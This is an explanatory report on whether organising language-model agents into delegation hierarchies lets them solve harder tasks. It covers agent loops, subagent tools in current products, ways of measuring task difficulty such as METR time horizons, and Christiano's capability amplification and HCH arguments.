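# Whether organising language-model agents into hierarchies lets them solve harder tasks

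## What are language-model agents, delegation and hierarchies?

A language-model agent is a large language model running in a loop. It reasons about a task, uses a tool such as a web search or a command line, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it has an answer. An agent can also delegate parts of its task to other agents, which can delegate parts of their own subtasks. The agents form a hierarchy when each one answers to the agent that gave it its subtask, similar to the departments and sub-departments of a firm.

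Engineers build such hierarchies partly to save time. The larger hope is that a well-organised group of agents can solve problems that a single agent with the same resources cannot. Researchers disagree about whether this is possible. The question also matters for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better system, which is then better at building the next. If organised copies of a model could do research that no single copy could, they might build a stronger model, and organised copies of that model could then do the same.

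### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A program assembles a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. It converts that text into tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes as numbers, and the model generates new tokens in response. If these form a final answer, the loop stops. If they form a request for a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, the program runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again.

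Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, put the same procedure into three equations:

*a*ₜ = π(*h*ₜ),  *o*ₜ = *E*(*a*ₜ),  *h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ ⊕ (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

The history *h* starts as the task description. At each step *t*, the model π picks an action *a* based on *h*, and the environment *E* returns an observation *o*. The program then appends the action and observation to the history, which serves as the agent's working memory. The history and any files the agent has saved are the only information about the task that carries over from one step to the next.

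An agent's history grows with every step, but a model can process only a limited number of tokens in one call. This limit, which covers input and output together, is called the context window. Bolin points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls while answering one request, which can exhaust the window. Codex therefore compacts its history, replacing it with a much shorter version once the token count passes a threshold. A single agent can then keep working long after its full history would have overflowed the window, though it works from a summary of its earlier steps. This matters when comparing single agents with teams, because one of the usual arguments for delegating is that it relieves a crowded context window.

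Engineers call the program around the model the harness. It supplies the prompts, tools, memory and any means of delegating. (Usage varies a little. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the prompts and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that calls the model.) *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, notes that any test of an agent tests the model and harness together. A comparison between a single agent and a hierarchy running on the same model is therefore a comparison between two harnesses, and either can lose because it was badly built.

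A single agent does the whole task itself, in one continuing history. Kim and colleagues count an agent as single even when it uses many tools or criticises and revises its own drafts, because it still makes every decision in one loop.

### One act of delegation

Inside the loop, an agent delegates the same way it uses any other tool. In an example from OpenAI's developer documentation, an agent receives the notes for two software releases and has to summarise what customers will notice and what they must change. One release adds a date filter to a search function. The other changes an export function to return a download link instead of the file, so customers have to update their own programs.

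The lead agent, which received the task, writes a subtask for each release, asking for the visible changes and the migration steps using only that release's notes. It sends each subtask through the harness's tool for starting subagents, and the harness opens a new loop for each, with its own history. Each subagent works through its notes and finishes with a message, which the harness passes back to the lead agent. The lead agent reads both messages and writes the combined summary. Its history has grown by a few actions and observations, however many steps the subagents took.

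Writing four sentences of release notes doesn't require two subagents. Delegation is useful when the intermediate work produces a lot of text, as when a subagent runs a program's whole test suite and reports only the failures. If the tests print 80,000 tokens of logs and the report takes 500, the lead agent's history grows by only those 500 tokens and the text of the instruction, while the logs stay in the subagent's history.

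A subagent usually starts with an almost empty context. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a manual page for the programming agent Claude Code, a new subagent receives a system prompt, the lead agent's message, and in most cases the project's standing instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code. It does not receive the conversation so far or the files that the lead agent has already read. The lead's message therefore has to contain everything particular to the task. If the user said earlier that a folder was off limits and the lead agent leaves that out, nothing in the subagent's context forbids touching the folder.

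Subagents sometimes work from an existing history. Claude Code can "fork" an agent, which gives the copy the parent's entire conversation. A lead agent can also send a follow-up to a subagent that has finished, and the subagent then continues with its history intact. Agents with separate histories can still share a workspace. In the hosted service that Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* documents, all the agents in a session share one file system, so one agent can save a long document and send another only the file's name.

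Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind use "delegation" in a stricter sense in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026). Besides dividing up a task, the delegator transfers authority and responsibility, matches the job to the recipient's abilities, and monitors the work. They think present systems mostly neglect these further steps and rely on simple heuristics. That seems a fair description of the products above, in which an agent delegates by writing a subtask for another agent and using what it returns.

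### Depth and width

A subagent that has the delegation tool can start subagents of its own, and repeated delegation produces a tree. The system described in OpenAI's *Multi-agent* names agents like folders on a computer. In its example, the lead agent is /root, and below it are /root/researcher, /root/reviewer and /root/reviewer/tester. The depth of a tree is the number of levels of delegation below the lead agent, so this tree has depth 2. If the lead agent's subagents cannot delegate, the tree has depth 1. Width is the number of subagents that work in parallel.

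A second level of delegation makes sense when a delegated task itself splits into parts. Anthropic gives the example of a reviewer subagent that starts a separate verifier for each of its findings. The verifiers report to the reviewer, and only the reviewer's summary reaches the lead agent. In a tree of depth 5, the lead agent may read information that has been summarised five times.

Trees also grow quickly. If every agent starts three subagents and the tree goes down five levels, it contains 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 subagents. The limits in current products differ a good deal:

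- Claude Code allows a depth of five. A subagent at the fifth level does not get the delegation tool.
- Anthropic's hosted service allows a depth of one, with at most 25 subagent threads open at a time.
- OpenAI's programming interface sets no limit on depth or on the total number of subagents, but by default it lets only three work at once across the whole tree. A large tree there would spend most of its time queuing.

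The number of subagents that one lead can usefully direct may differ from the number that the software permits. In the study of human organisations, the span of control is the number of workers that one manager can manage effectively, and Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to agents. The best span in human organisations varies with the goal, the field and how managers weigh cost against reliability, so there is little reason to expect a single best span for agents.

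Anthropic's hosted service also offers what it calls a dynamic workflow, which fits the tree structure less neatly. The lead agent writes a program that runs many agents in phases and passes results from one to the next. The lead agent supplies the plan and sees the outcome, while ordinary code manages the agents in between.

### Five ways to arrange agents

A tree is one of several ways to organise agents. Kim and colleagues compare five arrangements that differ in which agents communicate with each other and whether any agent is in charge.

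| Arrangement | How it works | Model calls | Hierarchy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single | One agent does everything in one history. | *k* | No |
| Independent | Several agents work without contact. A final step joins their outputs, with no vote or cross-checking. | *nk* | No |
| Centralised | A lead agent hands out subtasks over several rounds, and the subagents communicate only with it. | *rnk* + *r* | Yes |
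| Decentralised | Agents of equal standing exchange messages in rounds of debate and settle on an answer. | *dnk* | No |
| Hybrid | A lead agent directs the work, and the subagents can also message one another to a limited extent. | *rnk* + *r* + *p* | Yes |

In the third column, *k* is the number of steps each agent takes, *n* the number of agents, *r* the number of rounds the lead agent runs, *d* the number of rounds of debate and *p* the number of rounds of messages between subagents. The expressions are rough orders of magnitude, but they show that with *k* fixed, every arrangement of several agents makes many times more model calls than the single agent, which is why a naive comparison favours teams. Kim and colleagues correct for this by giving each member of a team fewer steps.

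The centralised and hybrid arrangements are hierarchies because one agent assigns work to others and assembles what they return. The independent arrangement is not, because no agent directs another, although their outputs are collected at the end. The study's results ranged from an 81% gain over the single agent to a 70% loss, depending on the task and the arrangement. Both hierarchies have depth 1, so the study provides no direct evidence about deeper trees.

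Real products do not always fit neatly into one category. In Claude Code, an ordinary subagent reports to the agent that started it, which is the centralised pattern. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental alternative, close to the hybrid pattern, in which a lead agent still coordinates but its teammates message each other directly and pick up jobs from a shared list. Ordinary subagents can also message each other if the lead agent has named them, and a system can switch from one pattern to the other during a task.

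### Faster, more reliable, or capable of more

Commercial products now use delegation. Current versions of Codex have subagents switched on by default, according to OpenAI, and the "Ultra" setting of ChatGPT can delegate without a request from the user. Anthropic opened delegation to developers on its hosted service in May 2026. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) presents delegation as a way to handle jobs that are too much for one agent to do well. According to OpenAI's documentation, delegation gives faster execution and better focus. These descriptions combine three claims that can be true or false independently.

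One possible benefit of a team is speed. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) reports a test in which two models, GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each built 50 web applications, both as a single agent and as a team of depth 1 with up to five subagents at once. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol's team took a median of 28 minutes, against 38 for the single agent. The team scored 90.4% and the single agent 89%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But at the same effort setting, the Opus team took more than twice as long as the single Opus agent.

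Another claim is that a team is more reliable than a single agent. An agent's results vary from run to run, and Anthropic distinguishes two measures of success over repeated attempts. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%. If a team raised the success rate of each attempt to 95%, pass^3 would rise to about 86%. Customers would pay for that improvement, but it wouldn't show that a team can solve harder tasks, because the single agent could already solve this one.

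The third claim, which the rest of this report examines, is that a hierarchy solves harder tasks, meaning tasks that a single agent with the same resources fails practically every time. Average scores are poor evidence for this, because they also rise when a team more reliably does what a single agent can already do sometimes. At medium effort, Sol's team scored 84.9% in the Vals AI test and the single agent scored 77.6%, a statistically significant difference. The score is the share of an application's tests that pass. Each set-up ran only once, so we can't tell whether the team gained by passing tests that the single agent would have passed on another run or tests that it would never have passed. The team also cost two and a half times as much, so the resources were not the same.

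However, making fewer mistakes at each step can let a system complete longer tasks. If a task has twenty steps and all must be right, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes it in about 36% of attempts, and one that manages 99% finishes it in about 82%. Over a hundred steps, the figures are 0.6% and 37%. A hierarchy that only caught more mistakes could therefore complete long tasks that a single agent almost never completes. Whether that counts as solving harder tasks depends on what makes a task hard.

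## What makes one task harder than another, and how can an experiment vary it?

### Five kinds of difficulty

Some tasks are hard only because they are long. When an agent renames a function in 400 files, each edit is trivial, but missing one breaks the program. Length was also the only source of difficulty in the twenty-step and hundred-step tasks above.

Other tasks are hard because each step needs the result of the one before, unlike the 400 edits, which can happen in any order or all at once. The web-research questions in the DeepDive collection have steps that depend on each other in this way. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the release year of a film. The agent has to identify a historic state in Southeast Asia, then its last ruler, then a legend about that ruler, and only then the film. The depth of dependencies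 is the length of the longest such chain of steps, however many levels of agents work on the task. A mistake near the start makes every later step wrong, and extra helpers cannot shorten the chain.

The amount of input can also make a task hard. Gandhi and colleagues use a second test, Oolong-Real, in which agents answer questions by combining information from transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games. The transcripts are at least 55,000 tokens long. Even if every passage is easy to understand, the answer may depend on a great many of them.

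Tasks also differ in the size of the search, which is the number of possibilities an agent may have to try before finding the right one. For example, a program might crash under only one of 5,000 combinations of settings. Each combination takes seconds to test, but testing the other 4,999 gives no clue about which one causes the crash.

Finally, a task may contain one hard step that can't be split into easier ones. For example, a mathematical proof might take thirty pages that are routine once somebody has thought of the right definition. A model that never finds the definition will fail, even if it could have written the thirty pages correctly.

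Delegation can clearly help with the first four kinds of difficulty. Several agents can divide the steps or the input, try many candidates at once, and check each link of a chain before any agent builds on it. It is less clear that delegation helps with the indivisible step. A lead agent can hand that step to a subagent, but a subagent running on the same model is only as likely as the lead agent to think of the definition, apart from any benefit of a cleaner context.

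There are two ways around this. If the model gets the hard step right once in a hundred attempts, and something can recognise the right answer, the model can keep trying until an attempt succeeds. A step that looks indivisible may also split into easier ones, though finding out how to divide it may be as hard as taking the step.

### Long tasks and large piles of short ones

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task repeated a thousand times rather than a thousand-hour task, because they could be divided among many people. It says the same of finding a few facts in ten million words. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already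 tried.

A hierarchy that solved the thousand problems in an hour would be fast, but by this definition it would not have solved a harder task than a single agent that can solve one of them. Oolong-Real is an intermediate case because its transcripts are easy to split up, but a single agent with a small context window fails at them.

### Success curves and the difficulty threshold

Once an experimenter has a scale of difficulty, the natural thing to plot is a success curve: the share of tasks a system solves at each level. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define it as

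*p*(*t*) = E[*Y* | *T* = *t*]

where *T* is the difficulty of a randomly chosen task and *Y* is 1 if the system solves it and 0 if not. If success falls steadily as difficulty rises, there is exactly one level at which *p*(*t*) = ½. That level is the system's difficulty threshold.

This invented example has three levels of difficulty. Systems A and B are hierarchies that use the same model as the single agent.

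| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 90% | 50% | 5% | 48% |
| System A | 99% | 70% | 5% | 58% |
| System B | 90% | 80% | 50% | 73% |

Both hierarchies raise the average score, but only B solves more of the hardest tasks than the single agent does. A is more reliable than the single agent on easier tasks, but fails just as often on the hardest ones.

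The average also depends on the mix of tasks. On a benchmark with 70 tasks from level 1, 25 from level 2 and 5 from level 3, A would score 87% and B 85.5%, so A would look like the better system. The difficulty threshold is more informative but still insufficient. The single agent's threshold is level 2, B's is level 3, and A's is about 2.3, interpolating linearly between its last two scores. A's threshold is therefore higher than the single agent's, even though A does no better on the hardest tasks. To find out whether a hierarchy solves harder tasks, an experiment has to compare scores at the hardest levels.

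The 5% is also ambiguous. It could mean that the single agent has a one-in-twenty chance on every level 3 task, or that it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest. In the first case, fourteen independent attempts would give it a better than even chance of solving any given task at least once, so repeated attempts might achieve everything B does. In the second case, more attempts would not help, and B would have extended what the model can do.

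Real agents are somewhere between the two, and fairly consistent from run to run. METR tested GPT-5, which has a threshold of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It solved about a third of them every time, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI system attempted the same task repeatedly, its runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if each run had succeeded independently at the success rate for tasks of that length.

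### Human time as a scale of difficulty

METR uses the time a skilled human needs as its scale of difficulty. It pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI system then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve of the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

where *t* is the human time, α reflects the system's ability and β says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when *p* = ½, so the threshold is *t* = 2^(α/β). METR calls it the 50% time horizon. If β were 0.69, each doubling of length would halve the odds of success, and a system with a four-hour horizon would solve a third of eight-hour tasks and a fifth of sixteen-hour tasks. The horizon is a measure of difficulty and not of how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they solve.

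In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, so a hierarchy that doubled a model's horizon would give a gain roughly equal to 3.6 months of progress in the models themselves.

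Human time lumps the five kinds of difficulty together, which is its most serious weakness as a scale for studying hierarchies. A ten-hour task may be ten hours of routine work, or nine hours of dead ends followed by a single idea. A hierarchy with a longer horizon than a single agent may therefore be better only at routine work.

Human time is also an uneven scale of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the relationship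 to stay regular for tasks longer than those METR has now. It may not hold at all outside software. On video-understanding tasks, METR found little correlation between human time and AI success.

The human times are uncertain. METR usually had about four attempts per task, and for 29% of the tasks it had no usable measurements and used an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), carried this uncertainty through the calculation. Counting the humans' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time barely changed. Errors of this sort should likewise have little effect on a comparison between a single agent and a hierarchy on the same tasks, because an error that multiplies every human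 time by the same factor multiplies both horizons equally.

A shortage of long tasks is harder to get around. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, only 31 of them took humans eight hours or more. This makes the horizon of a model like Claude Opus 4.6 hard to measure precisely. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the model's estimated horizon is about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if a hierarchy doubled that horizon, the result would be well inside the interval. The fitting procedure also matters more for long horizons. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in it, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while earlier models' changed less. The tasks that METR added in November are meant to relieve the shortage.

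Most of METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. The November update included some that need judgement, and the models did worse on them. For example, the models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The gap between horizons on tidy tasks and on ordinary work may be very large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated horizons on METR's scale from an index of general capability and compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google published for their own internal work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from converting the index to METR's scale, but a hierarchy's horizon on tidy tasks is a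 poor guide to what it could do in a research laboratory.

### Generating tasks of adjustable difficulty

An experimenter can build tasks with adjustable difficulty instead of relying on how long tasks take people. In TextCraft-Synth, for instance, an agent crafts an item from ingredients that it may first have to craft, and Gandhi and colleagues vary the depth of the recipe from two levels to nine. A program can generate any number of new tasks, so the model cannot have memorised the answers. The program can also check every intermediate item as well as the final one.

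Adjusting one setting can change several things at once. If every item needs two crafted ingredients, a recipe with seven levels takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 crafting steps, while a recipe in which every item needs only one takes seven. Both have the same depth of dependencies, but the first has about eighteen times as many steps, and far more of them can be done in parallel. An experimenter has to vary depth and number of steps separately to learn which of them delegation helps with.

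The larger weakness is that such tasks suit hierarchies by construction. A deep recipe is made up of shallow ones, and no single crafting step gets harder as the recipe gets deeper. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their subtasks mostly resemble smaller versions of the whole task, whereas real projects mix different kinds of work, such as retrieval, debugging and checking. Success on deep recipes is good evidence that delegation increases the number of steps an agent can manage, but very little evidence about whether it helps with a hard step that can't be divided. An experiment could test this by replacing one calculation in a chain of ten with a competition problem, then substituting harder and harder problems while keeping the length of the chain fixed.

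### Sorting an existing benchmark

Existing benchmarks contain more realistic work, and an experimenter can sort their tasks by how long they take people or by their makers' labels of easy, medium and hard. But tasks at different levels then differ in more than difficulty. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, points out that METR's early results for tasks of two to four hours were based on six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. A model that did badly on them may have been weak at long tasks or weak at cybersecurity. If a hierarchy had an advantage only in that range, the advantage could likewise come from the tasks' length or from their subject.

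The difficulty groups can also be very small. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three programming agents with and without subagents on samples from five benchmarks, keeping each benchmark's own difficulty groups. The sample from ProgramBench, where agents rebuild whole programs from a working copy and its documentation, had seven hard tasks, so one lucky run would raise that group's score by about 14 percentage points.

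ProgramBench was also too hard. No agent completely rebuilt a program, with or without subagents, so the number of finished tasks doesn't distinguish the two setups. The average share of tests passed was higher for Codex with subagents (58.3%) than without (53.5%), but that gain doesn't show whether either version is close to finishing a program. A benchmark can measure the upper end of the success curve only if its hardest tasks are slightly too hard for the single agent.

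An experiment that defines hard tasks as those a single agent failed, then tests a hierarchy on them, can show a large gain even if the hierarchy is no better than the single agent. Suppose the single agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. It fails about 50, which the experimenter labels hard. If it tried those again, it would solve about 25. A hierarchy with the same 50% chance would therefore seem to raise the success rate on hard tasks from 0% to 50%. This is regression to the mean. When tasks are chosen because the agent failed them, many of those failures were bad luck, so the results improve on the next attempt.

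The consistency of real agents makes the effect smaller but does not remove it. With the mix of tasks that METR reported for GPT-5, and assuming a 50% chance of success on the tasks with mixed results, a third of the tasks selected because the agent failed them once would be tasks it sometimes solves. A second run would solve about 17% of the selected tasks. Requiring several failures helps, but an agent that solves a task 20% of the time still has about a one-in-four chance of failing six attempts in a row.

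The remedy is to choose the tasks with one set of runs and then give both systems fresh runs. The single agent can then solve tasks it first failed by bad luck, and the spurious gain disappears. The selection still makes the hierarchy look better than a single agent of equal ability, because it includes the tasks that the single agent is weak at and leaves out any that only the single agent can solve. Choosing the hard tasks with a third, unrelated system avoids this bias, as does running the single agent on the tasks that the hierarchy failed.

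### Open problems

Unsolved problems are the most direct test of whether a hierarchy can do something new. Their answers cannot be in the model's training data, and no benchmark maker has limited their difficulty. Unsolved problems are also the closest to the research that recursive self-improvement would require.

Open problems are bad for measuring how much harder one task is than another, because they have no human completion time. A problem may be open because experts have failed to solve it for decades or because few people have tried, and some open problems have no solution of the kind people are looking for. A failure therefore reveals little about the system, and a success can't be placed on a scale of difficulty. Developers are also more likely to announce the problems their systems solved than the ones they gave up on. When a hierarchy does solve an open problem, the task was within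 its reach, but finding out whether the hierarchy was necessary requires giving a single agent the same problem and the same resources.

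## Can many copies of an agent do, in principle, what one copy cannot?

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano took up this question in 2016, years before language-model agents existed. He wanted to train AI systems that surpass people but still do what people want. Part of his plan was capability amplification, which turns a weak system into a stronger one by running it many times.

### From one policy to a stronger one

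Christiano starts with a policy *A*, a rule that takes an observation, such as a question, and returns an action, such as an answer. Suppose *A* takes one second to reply. The problem is to use *A* to build a better policy, *A*⁺, that has a whole day to reply. The builder may run as many copies of *A* as the day allows, let them talk to each other, and add human thinking or any other tool. *A*⁺ can use thousands of times more computation than *A*, as long as it gives better answers or can answer harder questions.

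In Christiano's example, *A* is asked whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and it replies that it doesn't know. A person then asks *A* how to measure solubility, and *A* replies that you measure how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person asks how much of each dissolves in a litre, and *A* answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar. The person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble, which is *A*⁺'s answer.

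*A* knew the relevant facts but couldn't put them together. The person chose the questions, however, so the example doesn't show that copies of *A* could have managed alone. Christiano goes on to describe schemes in which a copy of *A* takes the lead:

- One copy writes a hint, and the lead agent answers the question with the hint in front of it.
- The lead agent starts subagents and asks them questions before it answers.
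- Every subagent can start subagents of its own. Their messages can contain pointers to other agents, so an agent can pass on more material than it could read itself.
- The agents share an external memory and can run programs on it.

Today's harnesses have all of these features, with file names often serving as the pointers.

### Reachability, obstructions and HCH

A builder can amplify *A*⁺ again, but every round multiplies the computation required. Christiano therefore assumes that after each round, somebody finds an efficient policy to use as the starting point for the next, for example by training a model on the amplified answers. He then asks which policies this process can eventually produce.

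Let 𝒜 be the set of policies that can run efficiently, such as those that a ten-layer neural network can implement. Write *A* ⪰ *B* if we would be at least as happy with *A* as with *B* in any situation that might arise in practice. A policy *C* is reachable from *A* if either

- *A*⁺ ⪰ *C*, or
- there is a policy *B* in 𝒜 that is reachable from *A*, and *C* is reachable from *B*.

There is a chain of policies in 𝒜 from *A* to *C* in which amplifying each policy gives something at least as good as the next. *C* may be far better than *A*⁺, provided the chain has other policies in between.

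An obstruction is a division of 𝒜 into two parts, 𝓛 and 𝓗, such that *L*⁺ ⪰ *H* is false for every *L* in 𝓛 and every *H* in 𝓗. If a policy *C* is unreachable from *A*, we can construct an obstruction by putting *A* and everything reachable from it in 𝓛, and the rest of 𝒜, including *C*, in 𝓗. If *L*⁺ ⪰ *H* held for some *L* in 𝓛 and *H* in 𝓗, *H* would be reachable from *A* and so would already be in 𝓛.

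Adding copies may not help when a task requires information that the copies cannot get. Christiano imagines a person whose brain contains a random function of bit strings. The only way to learn the function's value for a string is to read the string to the person, one bit per second. If amplification lasts *N* seconds, no number of copies of *A* can learn the value for a string of *N* + 1 bits. Similarly, a thousand copies of a language model cannot deduce the result of a laboratory experiment if their training data neither contains nor implies it.

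Dividing the work can also keep agents from using an ability they already have. Wei Dai gave the example of translation, which a bilingual person may do well without being able to explain how. If no worker can see more than a few words, nobody can apply that skill to the whole sentence, and the translation gets worse. An ordinary hierarchy can avoid this by giving the whole sentence to one subagent, but only if it fits in that subagent's context window.

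The limit of repeated amplification is a process that Christiano calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Amplifying a policy that does nothing gives a person working alone. Amplifying it again gives a person who can consult people working alone, and each further round adds a level to the tree. Under some simple assumptions, the sequence converges to something very similar to HCH. Nobody could build the infinite tree, but it is an upper bound on amplification, so no amount of amplification will produce a policy that can do a task HCH cannot.

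### A theorem about unlimited consultation

Complexity theory gives a precise sense in which many limited copies can do more than one. It classifies problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the input, *n*. P is the class of problems an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, such as *n*² or *n*³ steps. PSPACE is the class of problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Complexity theorists generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than P.

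In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proved that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE by hearing two AI systems debate, if both debaters play perfectly. They also made the original statement about trees of copies. The paper points out that PSPACE can be defined as the problems that adversarial games of polynomial length can settle or, equivalently, as those that recursion of polynomial depth can settle. Debate matches the first definition and amplification the second.

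Suppose the copies are Go novices who know only the rules, and the lead agent has to find out whether Black can force a win from some position. It lists Black's legal moves and, for each one, asks a subagent whether White can force a win from there. If any subagent says no, Black can win. Each subagent answers its own question the same way, until the game is over and an agent only has to count the score. The answer is correct even though no agent understands strategy. But with 250 legal moves per turn and a limit of 200 turns, the tree would need roughly 10⁴⁸⁰ agents, far more than the about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

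*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) gives a full proof for HCH. The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each copy receives the machine's state and tape, works out one step, and hands the result to another copy. When the machine halts, the answer passes back up the chain. Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, extends the result to problems that take exponential time. In that proof, each copy works out a single symbol or state by asking other copies about the previous step, so no copy has to read the whole tape. If the copies can also exchange pointers to unlimited amounts of text, they can decide any problem that a computer can decide.

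The judge at the top of the tree does not have to read much either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) calculates how many bits of a debate the judge has to inspect. For every problem in PSPACE, that number grows no faster than the logarithm of the input size, so squaring the input size only doubles the bound.

All these results assume that the copies, unlike real agents, never make mistakes, are as numerous as the problem requires, and know in advance how to divide it. The theorem proves that a working procedure exists for every problem in PSPACE, but not that the copies could discover it. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows, which can be a poor guide to what is feasible at a given size. A commenter on Hubinger's proof points out that people can solve small instances of problems thought to be outside P, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, which is in P.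 Irving and colleagues call their own complexity arguments "analogies only".

Even rare mistakes can make a large tree fail most of the time. Suppose every agent asks two questions and the tree goes down ten levels, for a total of 2,047 agents including the lead. If each agent is right 99.9% of the time and any mistake spoils the answer, the tree succeeds in 13% of attempts. If three copies vote on every step and their mistakes are independent, it succeeds in over 99%. But METR found in repeated runs that copies of the same model tend to fail on the same tasks, and a vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the voters share.

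The theorem also compares unequal resources, since one copy has polynomial time and the tree has unlimited copies. By the definition of PSPACE, a single machine with polynomial memory and unlimited time can solve the same problems. One Go novice with a notebook could search the whole tree alone, following one line of play at a time and erasing it before starting the next. This would take about as much work as the novices did together. So the theorem shows that a huge amount of simple thinking can solve hard problems, but gives no reason to divide that thinking among several agents.

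### The textbook that nobody understands

The main objection to amplification is that some tasks require an understanding that no short-lived worker has time to acquire. Christiano raised it himself. He imagined asking HCH for a very good textbook on general relativity when each person works for only one day and has never encountered calculus. The argument has four steps:

1. Each worker stops after a day, and only written messages survive.
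2. There may be no set of notes that could teach such a person general relativity in a day.
3. Every sentence in the textbook has to convey the theory correctly.
4. The group can therefore succeed only if its members together have an understanding that none of them has individually.

Christiano thought this sounded like a hard problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the objection more specific in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. His workers also last a day, starting out with arithmetic and able to learn algebra by the evening. He asked how a group of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes. He chose this example because he could not think of an everyday metaphor that would explain the method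 well enough for someone without calculus to use it.

Yudkowsky accepts that a group can understand something its members do not. He compares this to the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent answers in Chinese by following written rules. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese. Likewise, his workers could execute by hand a program that understands calculus. But they would not know what the program was doing, so their good intentions would not make it safe.

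That is an argument about safety. If the only question is what the group can do, it is acceptable for the group to run a program it does not understand, and this is possible in principle. Derek Elkins of Ought, a non-profit that studied how to divide up thinking, built an interpreter for a minimal programming language entirely out of questions and answers (Ought, 2018). People had to work through only two short examples before the system could evaluate every later expression automatically. The difficulty is finding the right program, which the workers might never do. They could try every possible program in order of length if something could recognise success, but for anything as complicated as a mathematician, that search would never finish.

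Yudkowsky argues that amplification without an outside standard of success can only bring out abilities that the original system would reach by itself if it ran long enough. His example of a system with such a standard is AlphaGo, which improved by searching ahead, training a network to predict what the search would find, and then searching with the better network. The rules of Go always determined who had won. He contrasts this with an imagined network whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs, but only up to a point. Training another network to jump straight to the result of a long run would save time, but the moves would never improve past that point, because nothing in the process measures whether they win.

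Christiano accepted most of this. He called the difficulties legitimate and agreed that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. But he expected that people, even with little time each, would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter. He thought the disagreement was about how far thinking can be broken into pieces, and to settle it he suggested that they "actually run the experiment". He hoped the two of them could find simple tasks on which they expected different results, since inventing algorithms like Hessian-free optimisation was then far beyond machine learning.

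### Ought's experiments with people

Ought had already begun running such experiments with people in place of AI systems. It was testing factored cognition, the idea that people can solve complex problems in small pieces while each sees very little of the whole.

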